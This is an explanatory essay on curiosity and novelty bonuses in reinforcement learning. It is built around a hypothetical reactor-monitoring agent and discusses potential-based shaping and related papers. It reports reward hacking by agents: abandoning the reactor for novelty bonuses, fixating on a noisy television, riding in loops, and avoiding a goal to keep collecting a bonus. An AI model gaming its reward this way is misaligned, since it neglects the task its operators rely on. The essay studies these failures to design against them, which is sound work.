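Designers often reward novelty instead of penalising repetition. Suppose the reactor agent earns 1 a day for watching the reactor and 0.6 a day for touring the rest of the plant, where it occasionally finds a minor fault. It weights each day at nine tenths of the day before, so watching forever is worth 10 and touring forever is worth 6. If touring also earns a permanent novelty bonus of 0.5 a day, it is worth 11, and the best policy is to leave the reactor unwatched. Better training won't fix this, because a better learner will find the touring policy sooner. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration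 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias an agent away from the best policy.

A bonus that fades with visits does less damage. One common rule pays 1/√N on the Nth visit to a place. If the agent spends its days in one other room, it gets:

| Day in the room | Novelty bonus | Total for the day | Reward for watching the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
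| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 |

The agent goes back to the reactor after six days. But if the plant has a hundred such rooms, the agent will spend 600 days away before the bonuses stop being worth collecting. And if one room has a screen that never shows the same image twice, the agent may count each image as a new place, in which case the bonus will never fade. *BAMDP Shaping* gives a similar example of a television with infinitely many channels.

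### Paying for differences

There is a kind of bonus that never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential, and the agent receives only the difference in potential as it moves from state s to state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the control room has a potential of 0 and the rest of the plant has a potential of 5. Leaving the control room gives the agent a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Each further day away gives it 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. After discounting, these losses add up to 4.5 and exactly cancel the first reward, so touring forever is still worth 6 and watching is still worth 10. Coming back early doesn't help, because an agent that returns the next day loses 5, which is 4.5 after discounting.

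The daily loss works like a boredom signal. The agent gets a bonus for going somewhere interesting and then loses reward for staying there, but it can't make a net gain from either. Apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of bonus is safe in every task. For example, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in loops to collect the same bonus repeatedly.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for many learning agents, these bonuses have the same effect as changing the starting estimates of what each action is worth. The reactor agent would start with higher estimates for the rest of the plant and adjust them with experience. This explains why the bonus is safe and why it isn't a lasting drive.

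A potential that depends only on where the agent is can't reward it for what it has learned. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell solve this by treating learning as part of the decision problem. The agent's state then includes everything it has observed so far, so the potential can depend on its knowledge. They prove that a bonus based on such a potential never changes the best way to learn, and that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this.

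That result applies to a training process that compares whole learning methods. For an ordinary agent improving a single policy, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. Suppose the reactor agent's potential is a knowledge score from 0 to 100. The bonuses in each run of the task add up to the change in score from start to end. Once the score has reached 99, no policy can raise it by more than 1, so the bonus can hardly affect which policy is best.

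Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points a pull and the rest nothing. Agents with a potential equal to the number of different levers they had tried explored more than agents without a bonus, and still settled on the right lever. Other agents received a bonus for variety in their last ten pulls, which is close to a boredom signal triggered by repetition. Pulling ten different levers in a row gave a bonus of about 23 points a pull (using natural logarithms), more than twice what the right lever gave. As in the reactor problem, the signal kept drawing these agents away from the best action after they had found it, and they kept switching between the right lever and the others.

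The choice of potential also matters. In the driving task Mountain Car, a car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses a point for every step it takes to reach the flag. Agents that got a bonus for their distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as a potential made the bonus safe but didn't help them learn. A potential based on the furthest distance they had ever reached was also safe, and it helped them reach the flag sooner.

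*BAMDP Shaping* treats the noisy television as a case of reward hacking, since the agent collects a bonus for surprise that brings it no useful information. It proposes splitting curiosity into two potentials. One is the novelty of the agent's current state, measured by a fixed model. The other is the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved on a fixed set of test cases. Watching a noisy television can't keep improving that accuracy, however surprising each picture is.

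In a world of eight states with a television near the start and a reward at the far end, agents with a strong ordinary curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching television. Agents with the rewritten bonus learned to reach the reward faster than agents without a bonus. However, this world is very small, and someone still has to design the potentials by hand.

### The stuck gauge

A potential with an upper limit eventually stops pushing the agent to explore. That protects its goal, but it can also leave a mistaken subgoal in place. Suppose the reactor agent has learned to keep the coolant gauge at 290 degrees, and in the third year the gauge sticks at 290. The agent could then see perfect success every hour for seventeen years while the coolant overheats.

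A boredom signal could help here, because the agent learns nothing from a gauge that never moves. The signal would push the agent to check another instrument, which might show the true temperature. Without some such pressure, the agent could be as stuck as the survival agent that never retries an action it once found dangerous. But the signal would be nearly as strong for a working gauge on a steady reactor, so the agent can't use it to identify which subgoals are wrong.

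If a subgoal has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong each year, it has about a one in three chance of going wrong within twenty years. A yearly review would limit any such mistake to a year, as long as the review could detect it. *BAMDP Shaping* similarly suggests, for curiosity, replacing the fixed model and the test cases from time to time so that learning doesn't stagnate. They must stay the same within each run of the task, or the agent could benefit from changing them.

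### Turning curiosity off

Some people would give an agent a curiosity drive at the start and switch it off later. An agent that knows nothing can't work out that exploring will help it, so it needs a drive to make it explore. Later, an agent running a reactor, for example, will have learned that investigating surprises helps keep the reactor safe. It can then investigate them for that reason alone, as someone reads a dull manual to mend a boiler. By then the drive is a liability, since a curious agent might let a pump overheat to see what happens.

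*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* defends the second half of this argument. An AI with no fear of death can still avoid walking in front of trucks, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if one hit it. Likewise, it could study whatever surprises it because its plans work better when it understands the world, much as the paperclip maximiser explores without being bored.

A commenter there objected that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but it has to become a superintelligence first, and curiosity is a very effective way to do that. This is a reason to include the drive at the start, but not to keep it forever. Another commenter doubted that artificial agents need it even then, because they can pool their experience and learn from human records. Each copy could pursue one theory until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn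 from the result. That might work for cheap robots, but experiments with reactors would have to be run in a simulator.

A more serious objection, which also applied to removing boredom, is that the world may change after the drive is turned off. The usual reply is that a capable agent would notice that it was failing to update its beliefs, just as a chess program learns to protect its queen without a special reward for doing so. But a reactor changes as it ages, unlike the rules of chess. The agent with the stuck gauge sees no sign of a problem, so it has no reason to investigate more.

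Experiments give some support to reducing the drive over time. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers still typically set one fixed weight by hand, though the right balance may vary during training. In tests on language models, *ICPO* (2025) found that every schedule that reduced an intrinsic bonus beat keeping the bonus constant. The best schedule raised the bonus gradually before reducing it.

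Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four evolutionary search methods to set the strength of three rewards at each stage of training on two small grid puzzles. The agent could be rewarded for novelty, for having any effect on its surroundings, and for being near the goal. Every schedule the searches found started with novelty as the strongest of the three rewards.

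On the harder puzzle, all four schedules did at least slightly better than the task reward alone. The best one switched to nearness in the last third of training, while the other three ended with novelty dominant. On the easier puzzle, agents whose schedules kept novelty dominant averaged only 0.27, and seven in ten of their runs scored zero. The task reward alone averaged 0.87, and the two schedules that moved away from novelty averaged 0.90 and 0.76. The schedules that kept novelty dominant also used larger bonuses overall, so timing may not explain their low scores. Keeping all three bonuses equal throughout scored zero on both puzzles.

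### What it costs to keep them apart

The safe designs have done badly on at least one hard task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to make any intrinsic reward safe by taking back all the bonuses at the end of each episode. *BAMDP Shaping* objects that information doesn't lose its value when an episode ends. The final deduction can also be enormous, because it has to make up for discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step game becomes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last.

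Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge, and it never scored a point. A version that took back each bonus one step later did better, but still significantly worse than an ordinary novelty bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. They also tried fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. The other three methods do preserve the best policy in theory, but that doesn't help an agent that hasn't found it yet.

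Forbes and colleagues' method reduces the curiosity bonus only when it would make an action that is worse for the task look better, and only by enough to prevent that. A version that phased in these corrections during training outperformed the ordinary bonus (20 runs each, p = 0.038). The agent could therefore keep the bonus until the end of training without lowering its score.

However, the method relies on the agent's own estimates of which actions are best, and these estimates are poor early in training. Phasing in the corrections helps with early errors but not with persistent ones. If the reactor agent wrongly estimates that testing its gauges is a waste of time, the method will cut any bonus that would have made it test them.

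The reactor agent could use a different protection at each level. Boredom could prompt it to switch only among approved methods, though this would rule out any good method its designers hadn't thought of. A potential-based bonus could help it learn about the plant in the early years, if its designers can find a potential that works. Its subgoals would need regular review with separate instruments, which would take time away from watching the plant. Like the timer that restores a boredom signal, this review should be outside the agent's control.
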